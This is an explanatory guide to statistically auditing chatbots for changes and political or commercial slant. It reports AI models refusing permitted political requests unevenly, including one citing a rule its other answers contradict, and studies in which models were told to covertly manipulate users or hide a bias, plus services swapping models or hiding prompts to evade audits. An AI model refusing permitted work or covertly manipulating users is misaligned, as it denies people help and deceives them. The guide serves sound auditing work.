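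When a provider announces that it will retire a model, the auditor should run the old and new versions side by side for as long as possible and check that the scoring still works on the new one. GPT-5 phrased its refusals so differently from GPT-4.1 that AI Watchman needed an almost entirely new list of phrases to detect them. The old list would have missed many refusals and made GPT-5 look more willing to answer than it was.

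### A budget for a small group

Cen and colleagues spent $33,482 and used another $11,300 in donated credits over 16 weeks, largely because they asked every question in 22 versions. Dai and colleagues estimated that running AI Watchman weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 at 2025 prices, with one answer per page. Collecting repeated answers for each page could raise that cost a hundredfold.

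A newsroom or university group can manage with far fewer questions. Suppose it asks 40 sensitive questions and 20 controls, three times a day, of four models for six months:

60 questions × 21 repeats a week × 4 models × 26 weeks = 131,040 answers

The table assumes 100 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per answer, including any hidden reasoning the provider bills for. It also assumes prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, close to the averages Cen and colleagues paid Anthropic in 2024. Prices differ greatly between models, so a group would need to redo the sums with its chosen models' current list prices. The search fee, wages and subscriptions are also planning assumptions.

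| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| API answers | 131,040 at about 1.5 cents | $2,000 |
| Web search on one repeat in three | 43,680 at 4 cents, for the search and 10,000 tokens of retrieved text | $1,750 |
| Reruns after ten apparent changes | 20 questions × 100 repeats each time | $300 |
| App checks by hand | 10 questions × 4 apps × 3 days a week; 78 hours at $30 | $2,340 |
| App subscriptions | 4 at $20 a month | $480 |
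| Reading samples and checking scores | 2 hours a week at $30 | $1,560 |
| **Total for 26 weeks** | | **$8,430** |

Setting up the software would take a programmer perhaps another week. Doubling token prices would add about $3,600 to the total. The app checks produce only three answers per question each week, so they will reveal a large change quickly and a small one slowly, if at all. A group with less money should drop a model or some questions before it reduces the number of repeats, and keep checking the app that most of its audience uses.

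## Testing whether answers have changed

Suppose an auditor collects 200 answers about abortion from one chatbot each week. The chatbot refuses 8 times in the first week and 20 times in the second. The auditor needs to know how often chance alone would produce a gap this large.

The standard tool is a two-proportion test. The refusal rate was 4 percent in the first week, 10 percent in the second, and 7 percent (28 of 400) over both. The test divides the difference between the weeks by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance:

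z = (0.10 − 0.04) / √[0.07 × 0.93 × (1/200 + 1/200)] ≈ 2.35

If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 2 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.02). Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so an auditor who tracked only this topic would have reasonable evidence of a change.

### Many topics and many weeks

The evidence is much weaker if abortion is one of many topics, such as the 421 that AI Watchman tracks. At the 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about 21 false alarms each time the auditor compared two rounds. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 421 ≈ 0.0001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the topics below 5 percent. The p-value for the rise from 8 to 20 refusals is far above the new threshold.

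A stricter threshold requires more data. The number of answers needed each week is

n = [a√(2p(1 − p)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and p is their average. The threshold determines a, which is 3.85 here. The desired power, meaning the probability of detecting a real change, determines b, which is 0.84 for 80 percent. For a rise from 4 to 10 percent, n is about 800. With only 200 answers a week, the auditor would detect such a rise about 7 percent of the time, so finding nothing would be very little reassurance.

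Collecting 800 answers on each of 421 topics would cost about $5,000 a week at the 1.5 cents per answer assumed in the budget above. Naming fewer topics in advance would cost much less. Ten topics would need about 480 answers each, and a single topic would need about 280.

Testing every week also produces false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran an ordinary z-test after each new observation, as many companies do when they monitor AI systems. The test raised a false alarm on 75 percent of the data streams in which nothing had changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delay in detecting a change. An auditor can manage that trade-off with a running score called an e-process.

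Suppose the refusal rate has long been 4 percent and the auditor wants to notice a rise to 10 percent. The score starts at 1. Each refusal multiplies it by 0.10/0.04 = 2.5, and each ordinary answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.96 ≈ 0.94. If the true rate is still 4 percent, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks it. The 20 refusals and 180 answers of the second week would raise the score to about 820. That is convincing evidence of a change for one topic but falls short of the 8,420 needed for 421 topics.

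The score depends heavily on the baseline. If the old refusal rate was really 6 percent, the same week's answers would raise the score only to about 11, and 8 refusals in 200 answers are too few to tell whether the old rate was 4 percent or 6. Several weeks of earlier answers therefore make a better baseline than one week.

### Repeated answers to the same question

The calculations so far assume 200 independent answers. An auditor is more likely to have asked 10 questions 20 times each, and answers to the same question tend to agree. If the questions differ from week to week, the usual correction multiplies the variance by

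1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 6.7 times larger. The 200 answers are then worth about 30 independent ones, z falls to 0.91, and p rises to about 0.36.

This correction is usually too strict when the same questions appear in both weeks, because a question that the chatbot always refuses doesn't contribute to the difference. The auditor should look at the change in each question instead. If all 12 extra refusals came from one question that went from 0 refusals to 12, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot now treats that question differently (p ≈ 0.00005 for the question alone), but almost no evidence of a change on abortion in general. A rise of one or two refusals on each of the ten questions would be much stronger evidence of a general change. With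 no real change, each question would be as likely to go down as up, and all ten would move in the same direction only 2 times in 1,024 (p ≈ 0.002).

The smallest p-value this test can give depends on the number of questions, not on how many times the auditor repeats them. Ten questions are too few to reach the corrected threshold of 0.0001, which takes at least 15. An auditor with fewer than 15 can still show that answers to the listed questions changed, but should limit the claim to those questions.

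### Two different things to test

Research on changes in chatbots grew quickly after Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March and 22.1 percent in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27 percent of its answers changed. To check how much of this was chance, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. The March version's answers differed between runs 2.8 percent of the time, and the June version's differed 7.0 percent of the time.

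Many people took the most famous result, on prime numbers, to mean that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the researchers had tested only primes. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so a change in the default answer looked like a loss of ability. The current version of the study includes 500 composite numbers and still finds that accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, which partly answers the objection, but it also confirms that the June version called almost every number composite. Anyone testing a chatbot for slant could make a similar mistake by asking only questions on which one party looks bad.

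Later methods mostly check either whether anything in the system has changed, including the model, its instructions and the computers it runs on, or whether answers on a politically or commercially sensitive topic have changed. Hardware-based proof of which model is running would show whether the model has changed, but only with the provider's cooperation.

A change in a chatbot's answers is weak evidence that someone has tried to influence them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests at a time and compares the answers with an earlier set. In December 2025 the monitor reported a change at the hosting company Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched hardware suppliers. The monitor had correctly detected a change, but nobody had tried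 to influence the answers.

### Testing a topic: averaged text embeddings

Refusals are easy to count, but a chatbot can keep answering and shift its emphasis. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, test for this by adapting a method that Levin and colleagues developed to detect copied system prompts. It has five steps:

1. Ask a fixed set of open questions about the topic several times each, before and after the suspected change.
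2. Convert every answer into a list of numbers (a text embedding), as Cen and colleagues did in the 2024 election study.
3. Average the lists for each period and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, s, which is 1 minus the cosine distance used in that study.
4. For each question, shuffle the old and new answers together, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate s. Repeat this thousands of times.
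5. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which s is as low as the real value or lower.

Shuffling within each question keeps repeated answers from distorting the test. The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be, so an auditor using a threshold of 0.0001 needs well over 10,000 shuffles. This adds very little work because the shuffles reuse the same answers.

Kröger and Barkett gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 system prompts with and without an added bias, and asked five general questions in each experiment. Across all experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 real differences and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons of identical prompts. In the hardest experiment, they prompted the model to sympathize with a conspiracy theory but not to mention this, and asked about subjects such as economic inequality and schools. The test detected the difference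 in 185 of 186 cases.

These results are encouraging, but most of the biased prompts gave the model a whole worldview. A subtler instruction, such as to give slightly more weight to economic growth, would be harder to detect. The test can also be too sensitive. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could produce a detectable difference. A significant result means that the answers differ on average, perhaps only in tone or length. It doesn't show which side benefits, so the auditor has to read a sample of the answers or score their positions separately.

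### Testing the whole system

**Model equality testing.** Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers word by word. The auditor collects about 10 answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the service, and the same number from a reference, which can be the same service at an earlier date. For any two answers x and y to the same prompt, the similarity k(x, y) is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

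average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

The test statistic is near zero if old and new answers resemble each other as much as they resemble other answers in their own group. Repeatedly shuffling the answers between the groups and recomputing the statistic gives a p-value.

In simulations, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting changes such as watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one of Meta's Llama models as served by one company, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the model Meta had published, some by as much as if the company had substituted another model.

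When a model was trained further on computer code, the test also detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs. This makes the test good for detecting changes in general, since retraining a model for one purpose also affects its output on other subjects. But a positive result on political prompts doesn't show that the change was political. Formatting differences can also produce misleading results. The test flagged one service mainly because the service left out the space at the start of each answer.

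**The rank-based uniformity test.** That formatting error came to light in Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. Their own method works only for open-weight models, because the auditor needs a trusted local copy. It sends 100 ordinary user messages to the service once each, and generates 100 answers to each message locally. The local model then scores every answer by how unexpected its words are. (The score is the average logarithm of each word's rank among the model's predictions.) The rank of the service's answer to message i is

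rᵢ = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number of ties) / 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from that. With the n ranks in ascending order, its statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ[(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

To see how well their method resists evasion, Zhu and colleagues had the service answer only some messages with the altered model. Averaged over every possible share of altered answers, their test caught hidden jailbreak prompts 86 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 75 to 82 percent for model equality testing. It also detected further training on only 500 examples. Zhu and colleagues' test did no better than chance at detecting mild quantization of Gemma and Mistral models.

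A provider would struggle to recognize the audit's messages and treat them differently, because they look like normal traffic and each appears only once, although the researchers did not test a provider that knew the method. The auditor needs a downloadable copy of the same model, so the method could be used on some Chinese companies' hosted models but not on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A consumer app built on an open model would fail the test just for having a system prompt, unless the auditor gave the local copy the same one.

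**Log probability tracking.** Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These contain far more information than the one token the model chose. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. They repeat this about 10 times in each period, average the log probability of each token, and calculate

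S = (1/n) Σ|āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i before and after, and n is the number of tokens seen. Shuffling again gives a p-value. The averaging is necessary because log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nobody changes the model.

The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models. The table gives each method's AUC and the cost of hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1 prices. AUC is the probability that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

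| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard test | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probability tracking could detect a single step of further training on one example. It was less effective at detecting LoRA, a form of training that needs less computing power and makes much smaller changes to the model.

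Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 probable changes. Only one was at xAI, in Grok 4, and none were at OpenAI. When they asked companies about suspected changes, two hosting companies declined to give details, and xAI and another company didn't reply.

Only 23 percent of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method also examines only the first token of a reply to a meaningless prompt, so it would probably miss a filter that acts only on election questions or a change in which websites the chatbot searches.

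For services that don't return log probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first words. When the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, most prompts always produce the same first word. On a border input the first word still varies, and even a tiny change to the model can make it favor one of the two words.

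1. Send a thousand or more very short prompts, three times each, and keep those that produce more than one first word.
2. Sample five of these border inputs 50 times each as a baseline.
3. At each later check, sample each one three times and calculate how far the mix of words has moved from the baseline (half the sum of the absolute differences in their shares).
4. Average the result over the five prompts, and report a change if the average stays high.

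Using several prompts makes false alarms less likely. If two words are equally likely, three samples will all give the same word a quarter of the time, even though nothing has changed. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

In laboratory tests, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model equality testing reached 0.88 at $67. In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one of these cases, the hosting company Together AI had announced in its change log that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

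In a separate survey of 131 endpoints, about 78 percent had at least one usable border input. The survey covered only inexpensive models, so the figure may not apply to the most capable ones. The method also fails when a model reasons before answering and the service hides the reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first word the model produces. After a real change, the auditor may have to find new border inputs, since the old ones may no longer produce ties.

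### Combining an alarm with a topic test

Topic tests can establish that political or commercial answers changed, but they are too expensive to run on everything all the time. The cheap methods can't establish this, but they can run every hour, so it is best to use both and to collect more answers on sensitive topics as soon as a cheap method raises an alarm. Auditors can also use the alarm's date to divide the record into before and after. An auditor who instead tries every possible date and keeps the one with the most striking change will find many changes that aren't real.

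A quiet alarm shouldn't cancel the topic tests, however, because the alarm can miss changes to filters, search and the app's instructions.

The six-month budget in the previous section covers 40 sensitive questions and 20 controls, which the group puts to four models 21 times a week. If the sensitive questions form four topics of ten, each topic gets 210 answers a week from each model. A sensible procedure would be:

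1. **Write the plan first.** List the topics, the measures (such as refusals or which product comes first) and the threshold. Sixteen weekly tests for 26 weeks make 416. Allowing for another 84 after alarms brings the total to 500, so the threshold for reporting a change is 0.05 / 500 = 0.0001.

2. **Run an alarm every hour.** Use log probabilities where the service returns them and border inputs where it doesn't. If neither works, run model equality testing once a day.

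3. **Test each topic every week.** Compare the new answers with the previous eight weeks, and treat p < 0.05 as a reason to look further. About 21 of the 416 tests will reach this level by chance.

4. **Confirm with new answers.** For each flagged topic, collect about 450 more answers, which costs about $7. Compare only these with the same eight weeks, shuffling within each question, and apply the 0.0001 threshold. If the answers were fully independent, steps 3 and 4 together would catch a lasting rise in refusals from 4 to 10 percent about three times in four. Following up all 21 false leads would cost about $140.

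5. **Subtract the change in the controls.** If refusals on control questions rose from 3 to 8 percent while those on abortion rose from 4 to 10, the extra rise on abortion is only 1 point. With 200 answers in each group, the margin of error is nearly 7 points, so there would be no evidence that the chatbot had singled out abortion.

6. **Check the grader.** If an AI model scores the answers, a change in that model can look like a change in the chatbot. Li recommends having the grader regularly rescore a fixed set of old answers that people have already labeled. Those answers never change, so if their scores move, the grader has changed. In Li's main test, this caught a silent update to the grader in all 60 runs and never blamed the system being graded.

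7. **Test the consumer app separately.** Ask the short list of questions by hand after any alarm or confirmed change. Collect 20 or more answers to each within a day or two, before the provider can reverse the change.

When a topic passes all these checks, the auditor should publish the number of questions whose answers changed, the size of the change and several complete answers from each period. A change too small for any reader to notice can still have a p-value of 0.0001, so readers need to see the answers to judge whether the change matters.

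## Testing for slant without an earlier record

The tests in the previous section compare new answers with old ones, so they can't find a slant that the chatbot has had since launch. To find one, an auditor needs another basis for comparison, such as other companies' chatbots, the same chatbot's answers about a rival party or product, or a written standard of neutrality.

### Comparing a chatbot with others

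*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) compares a suspect system with models from other companies, which are unlikely to share its provider's private interests. The researchers tested eight systems, including DeepSeek-R1 on both DeepSeek's own service and Amazon's, and Meta's Llama 4 as both the downloadable model and the Meta AI chatbot. They asked every system the same questions and used two measures of how much each differed from the rest.

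**Distance between answers.** Like the topic test in the previous section, this measure uses text embeddings. If eᵢⱼ is the embedding of system j's answer to question i, the distance of that answer from the others is

δᵢⱼ = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ cosine distance(eᵢⱼ, eᵢₖ)

where K is the number of systems and the sum covers every system k except j. Averaging over all the questions gives the system's score. A one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that their variances are equal, then shows whether the suspect's score is significantly higher than the others'.

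**A judge's ratings.** Another language model rates each answer on a scale from factual to openly censored or self-serving. If sᵢ is the rating for question i, the suspect's deviation is

dᵢ = sᵢ(suspect) − median of sᵢ(others)

and its score is the median of these deviations. Arbabi and Kerschbaum use medians because the step from 2 to 3 on such a scale may not equal the step from 8 to 9. To test significance, they draw 20,000 random resamples of the questions and count how often the suspect's lead over the other systems disappears.

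| Suspect and subject | Questions | Average distance, suspect / others | p-value for distance | Lead in two judges' ratings (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 on China | 100 | 0.056 / 0.023 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 and 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on US politics | 100 | 0.030 / 0.028 | 0.08 | 0 and 0 |
| Meta AI on Meta | 50 | 0.052 / 0.027 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.75 and 2.5 |

The US questions were a control, and they make it unlikely that DeepSeek-R1 simply writes differently from other models. They also exposed a fault in the distance test. When the researchers treated each system in turn as the suspect, the test flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI on US politics, although neither judge rated their answers as unusual. A large distance therefore justifies a closer look but is not enough to establish slant.

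Comparing hosts gives a better idea of where a slant comes from. Amazon's copy of DeepSeek-R1 did not stand out on China, and the downloadable Llama 4 did not stand out on Meta. If the copies share the same weights, the difference must come from something DeepSeek or Meta added to its own service, such as a system prompt or filter. But either company could have been running a different version under the same name, which an outsider can't easily rule out.

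The main weakness of comparing models is that it misses any influence that affects all of them equally. If every model had learned the same state media articles, and this raised every rating by 3 points, the difference between the suspect model and the others would still be zero. Arbabi and Kerschbaum used mostly Western models for comparison and acknowledge that others could give different results. An unusual answer may also be correct. If only one chatbot described a scandal accurately, its answer would differ most from the rest.

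### Paired prompts: criticizing leaders in different countries

Paired prompts compare a model's answers about one subject with its answers about another, so they can reveal a slant that every model shares. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies this way, including Meta. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust and had no role in the research.

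The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Researchers asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about a named leader, an office, an institution and the government in each place. Other prompts asked for yes-or-no opinions or for material about violence. The researchers repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 answers. They sent all the requests in English from Australia.

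On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. The Board counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal, so it caught evasions that a search for stock phrases would miss. The odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places after allowing for differences between models, places and targets. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27, so the size of the difference is much less certain than its direction.

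The average conceals large differences between models. (The Board's label for the first model is "Claude Sonnet 4", but the version it lists is 4.5.)

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
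| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers criticizing Donald Trump and all five criticizing King Charles. It refused all five for each of Xi Jinping, Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman and Thailand's king. When it refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president, it cited a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but its flyers about Trump contradict that rule.

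Local law doesn't explain everything either. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. (The Board's table on Taiwan seems to have swapped the Gemini and DeepSeek rows, since their figures match its text only if the labels change places.)

The flyer prompts also differ in more than the name. Each one places the protest in the country concerned, and handing out flyers against the king risks prison in Bangkok but not in London. A model that refuses may be responding to that danger. When models advised against joining protests in restrictive places, 57 percent of the answers mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive places. Adding "I live in Brisbane and the protest is here" to every prompt would help separate concern for the user from deference to the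 ruler.

Moving a DeepSeek model off the company's servers doesn't necessarily remove a slant. The Board reached both DeepSeek models through Google's cloud, where V3 still favored China's authorities in all 60 opinions it gave and R1 did so in 84 percent of its 56. These results may differ from Arbabi and Kerschbaum's because the Board's blunt yes-or-no questions brought out a preference that theirs didn't, or because the two teams tested different releases of R1.

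The Board says it can't determine the cause, which could be training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of these. The companies haven't helped identify it. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reported that several companies did not immediately reply to the Associated Press. A month later, Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

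### Two worked pairs

The brands, the senator and the results below are invented.

An auditor suspects that a shopping site's assistant protects a blender brand called Norvik. The auditor writes ten questions such as "My Norvik blender failed after 14 months. Should I switch to another brand?" and makes a second version of each about a rival brand, Tallis. The auditor asks each version 20 times, each time in a new conversation, and gets 200 answers per brand. The assistant recommends switching in 30 of the Norvik answers (15 percent) and 70 of the Tallis answers (35 percent), a gap of 20 percentage points.

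Norvik may deserve some of this advantage, perhaps because its blenders are cheaper to repair. To allow for that, the auditor puts the same questions to three other chatbots, which recommend switching in 26 percent of Norvik answers and 32 percent of Tallis answers. The shopping assistant's gap is therefore 14 points larger than theirs. The margin of error is about 10 points if the answers are independent, and possibly more if they aren't. The auditor has fair evidence that something specific to this assistant favors Norvik, but not that Norvik paid for it.

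To test for slant toward a party, the auditor asks a chatbot, "A Republican senator missed 40 percent of votes this year. Should voters be worried?" and then asks the same about a Democratic senator. Because neither question names a real senator, differences between real politicians' records can't justify a difference in the answers. The auditor collects 200 answers per party using ten such questions, replaces the party names with "Party X" and has two people count the answers that include an unprompted excuse, such as illness. They find excuses in 88 answers for one party (44 percent) and 52 for the other (26 percent), a gap of 18 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9.

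Three other chatbots show roughly the same gap. The audited chatbot is slanted on these questions, but the slant probably comes from something the models share, such as their training text, rather than from pressure on this provider alone. The auditor might have accused the provider of taking sides if they had tested only its chatbot. Comparing the four chatbots without the pair would have shown nothing unusual.

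### Companies' neutrality scores

*Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness* describes a neutrality test of 1,350 prompt pairs that Anthropic published in November 2025. The two prompts in each pair request the same kind of help but take opposing political positions, and a Claude model grades whether the answers are equally helpful. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) lists scores of 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for two Claude models, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

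Claude could be biased when grading its own answers, so Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether a polite evasion counts as unequal treatment. An auditor looking for covert pressure should count it, since evading questions is an easy way for a chatbot to protect someone.

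A good score also applies only to the kinds of request in the test. Claude models refused 3 to 5 percent of Anthropic's prompts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 percent of the Oversight Board's requests about restrictive places.

OpenAI's test, from October 2025, uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question written from different political positions. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that the topics came from US party platforms and cultural debates. A language model grades each answer for five faults, which Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* lists:

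- dismissing the user's view
- escalating the user's political language
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3. The Decoder also reports that strongly liberal prompts still produced more bias than conservative ones. An average over all prompts could hide such a difference, so an auditor should also ask for the results by political position.

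OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* leaves web search out of the test. That is a reasonable way to isolate the model, but the score therefore provides no evidence about planted pages or about a provider that favors some news sites. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Since most conversations have nothing to do with politics, this figure doesn't measure how often political answers are slanted.

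### Political quizzes

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes an outside test of seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini, Grok, Arya (from the conservative social network Gab) and Truth Search (from Trump's Truth Social). Researchers gave them the 62-question Political Compass Test and Pew's 16-question typology quiz. They asked each question three times in new chats and recorded each chatbot's most frequent answer. If a chatbot refused to pick an option, they told it to pick one, up to five times.

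The researchers had no earlier record of their own, so they copied the wording of a 2024 study by David Rozado and compared their results with his. Most of the mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left, and the researchers found no evidence of a meaningful shift toward the Trump administration. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass but came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz, which suggests that neither quiz reliably measures a chatbot's politics.

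Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet scored left of center on both quizzes. A chatbot can therefore cite slanted sources without giving similarly slanted quiz answers, so auditors should test the two separately. Arya gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 percent of the questions, and reporting only its most frequent answers hides this. A quiz also has little to score when a chatbot refuses to answer, as Gemini consistently did and as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

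Brookings also criticizes the companies' own tests because outsiders can't tell how the companies developed them or whether a model could be tuned to pass. This criticism applies more to OpenAI, since Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions. But publishing them makes it easier to tune a model to pass, so an auditor should write some new prompt pairs before relying on Anthropic's.

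### How much the wording matters

A chatbot's political score depends on how the tester asks. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that a user's stated ideology had a larger effect on political answers than any other personal detail in every model tested.

Chance also affects a model's answers. When the researchers repeated one set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen 3.6 27B gave contradictory answers to 17 percent of them, and the rate was higher for open-ended answers.

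*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) proposes measuring this noise before interpreting a score. Its method separates variation caused by the model's randomness from variation caused by language, phrasing and the format of the answer options. An auditor can do a simple version by rewording each question several ways and reporting the range of scores. If rewording the questions moves a chatbot's score by 4 points, a score 3 points left of center is not evidence of a slant.

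### When equal treatment conflicts with accuracy

A stable neutrality score can still reward the wrong behavior. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for proof that Biden won the 2020 election, then for proof that Trump did. An accurate chatbot will help with the first request and correct the second, so a grader looking for equal help will mark it down but pass a chatbot that is vague about both. Comparing refusal rates has the same problem. GPT-5.2 treated the Oversight Board's two groups of places almost equally, but it refused nearly a quarter of the requests about each.

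The best remedy is to sort the questions before testing. Auditors can grade responses for accuracy when a question has a well-established answer, and test for equal treatment only on disputes about values or on pairs of questions with identical facts. People will disagree about where some questions belong, so auditors should publish the sorted list and show whether moving the disputed questions changes the result.

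### Automated detectors and rare slants

An auditor with thousands of answers may want a model to pick out the manipulative ones. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well this works for ten kinds of "hidden intention", including commercial and political manipulation. They instructed two small models to manipulate the user whenever a certain topic came up, and collected answers to 4,000 prompts, half of which triggered the manipulation. Other models then judged the answers, given either a description of the manipulation to look for or only a general instruction to find any.

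Judges did better when given a description of what to look for. With the description, GPT-4.1 missed 12 percent of manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean ones. Without it, those rates were 20 and 19 percent. Newer or more deliberate models were not consistently better, although the study doesn't cover the latest ones.

Half the answers in this test were manipulative, which is far more than an auditor should expect in practice. The share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is

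precision = TPR × π / [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)]

where π is the share of answers that are manipulative, TPR is the share of those that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of clean answers that it wrongly flags. The table applies this formula to the average error rates that Srivastav and colleagues report.

| Judge | Manipulative answers missed | Precision if 10% are manipulative | If 1% are | If 0.1% are |
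|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told what to look for | 12% | 49% | 8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, not told | 20% | 32% | 4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4, not told | 27% | 45% | 7% | 0.7% |
| o3, not told | 52% | 64% | 14% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, not told | 2% | 14% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

As with the classifiers for embedded ads, most flags are wrong when the behavior is rare. If 1 percent of answers show it, someone would have to read about 12 flagged answers to find each real case, even when GPT-4.1 does the flagging and is told what to look for. Real manipulation may be harder to catch, because the test used obvious examples in single answers.

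Srivastav and colleagues also found all ten kinds of behavior in publicly available models, using prompts designed to elicit them. But "hidden intention" is too strong a term for some of these cases. In one, a very small DeepSeek model compared two car brands and wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet", which could easily be a glitch.

Paired prompts make an imperfect judge much more useful, because the auditor can compare how often the judge flags each side without trusting any single flag. Suppose 2 percent of answers about one product are manipulative, and 12 percent of answers about its rival. GPT-4.1, told what to look for, would flag about 11.6 percent of the first group and 19.4 percent of the second. Most of the flags would be wrong, but the auditor could still detect the difference from the gap of nearly 8 points. This works only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on both sides, so the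 auditor should hide the names of the products or parties before grading and check a sample from each side by hand.

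## Working out what caused a change

After tests confirm that a chatbot's answers changed, an auditor still has to find out which part of the system changed and who wanted the change. The auditor can use the answers to judge which explanations are more likely, but needs other evidence to establish either point.

### Why answers alone cannot settle the cause

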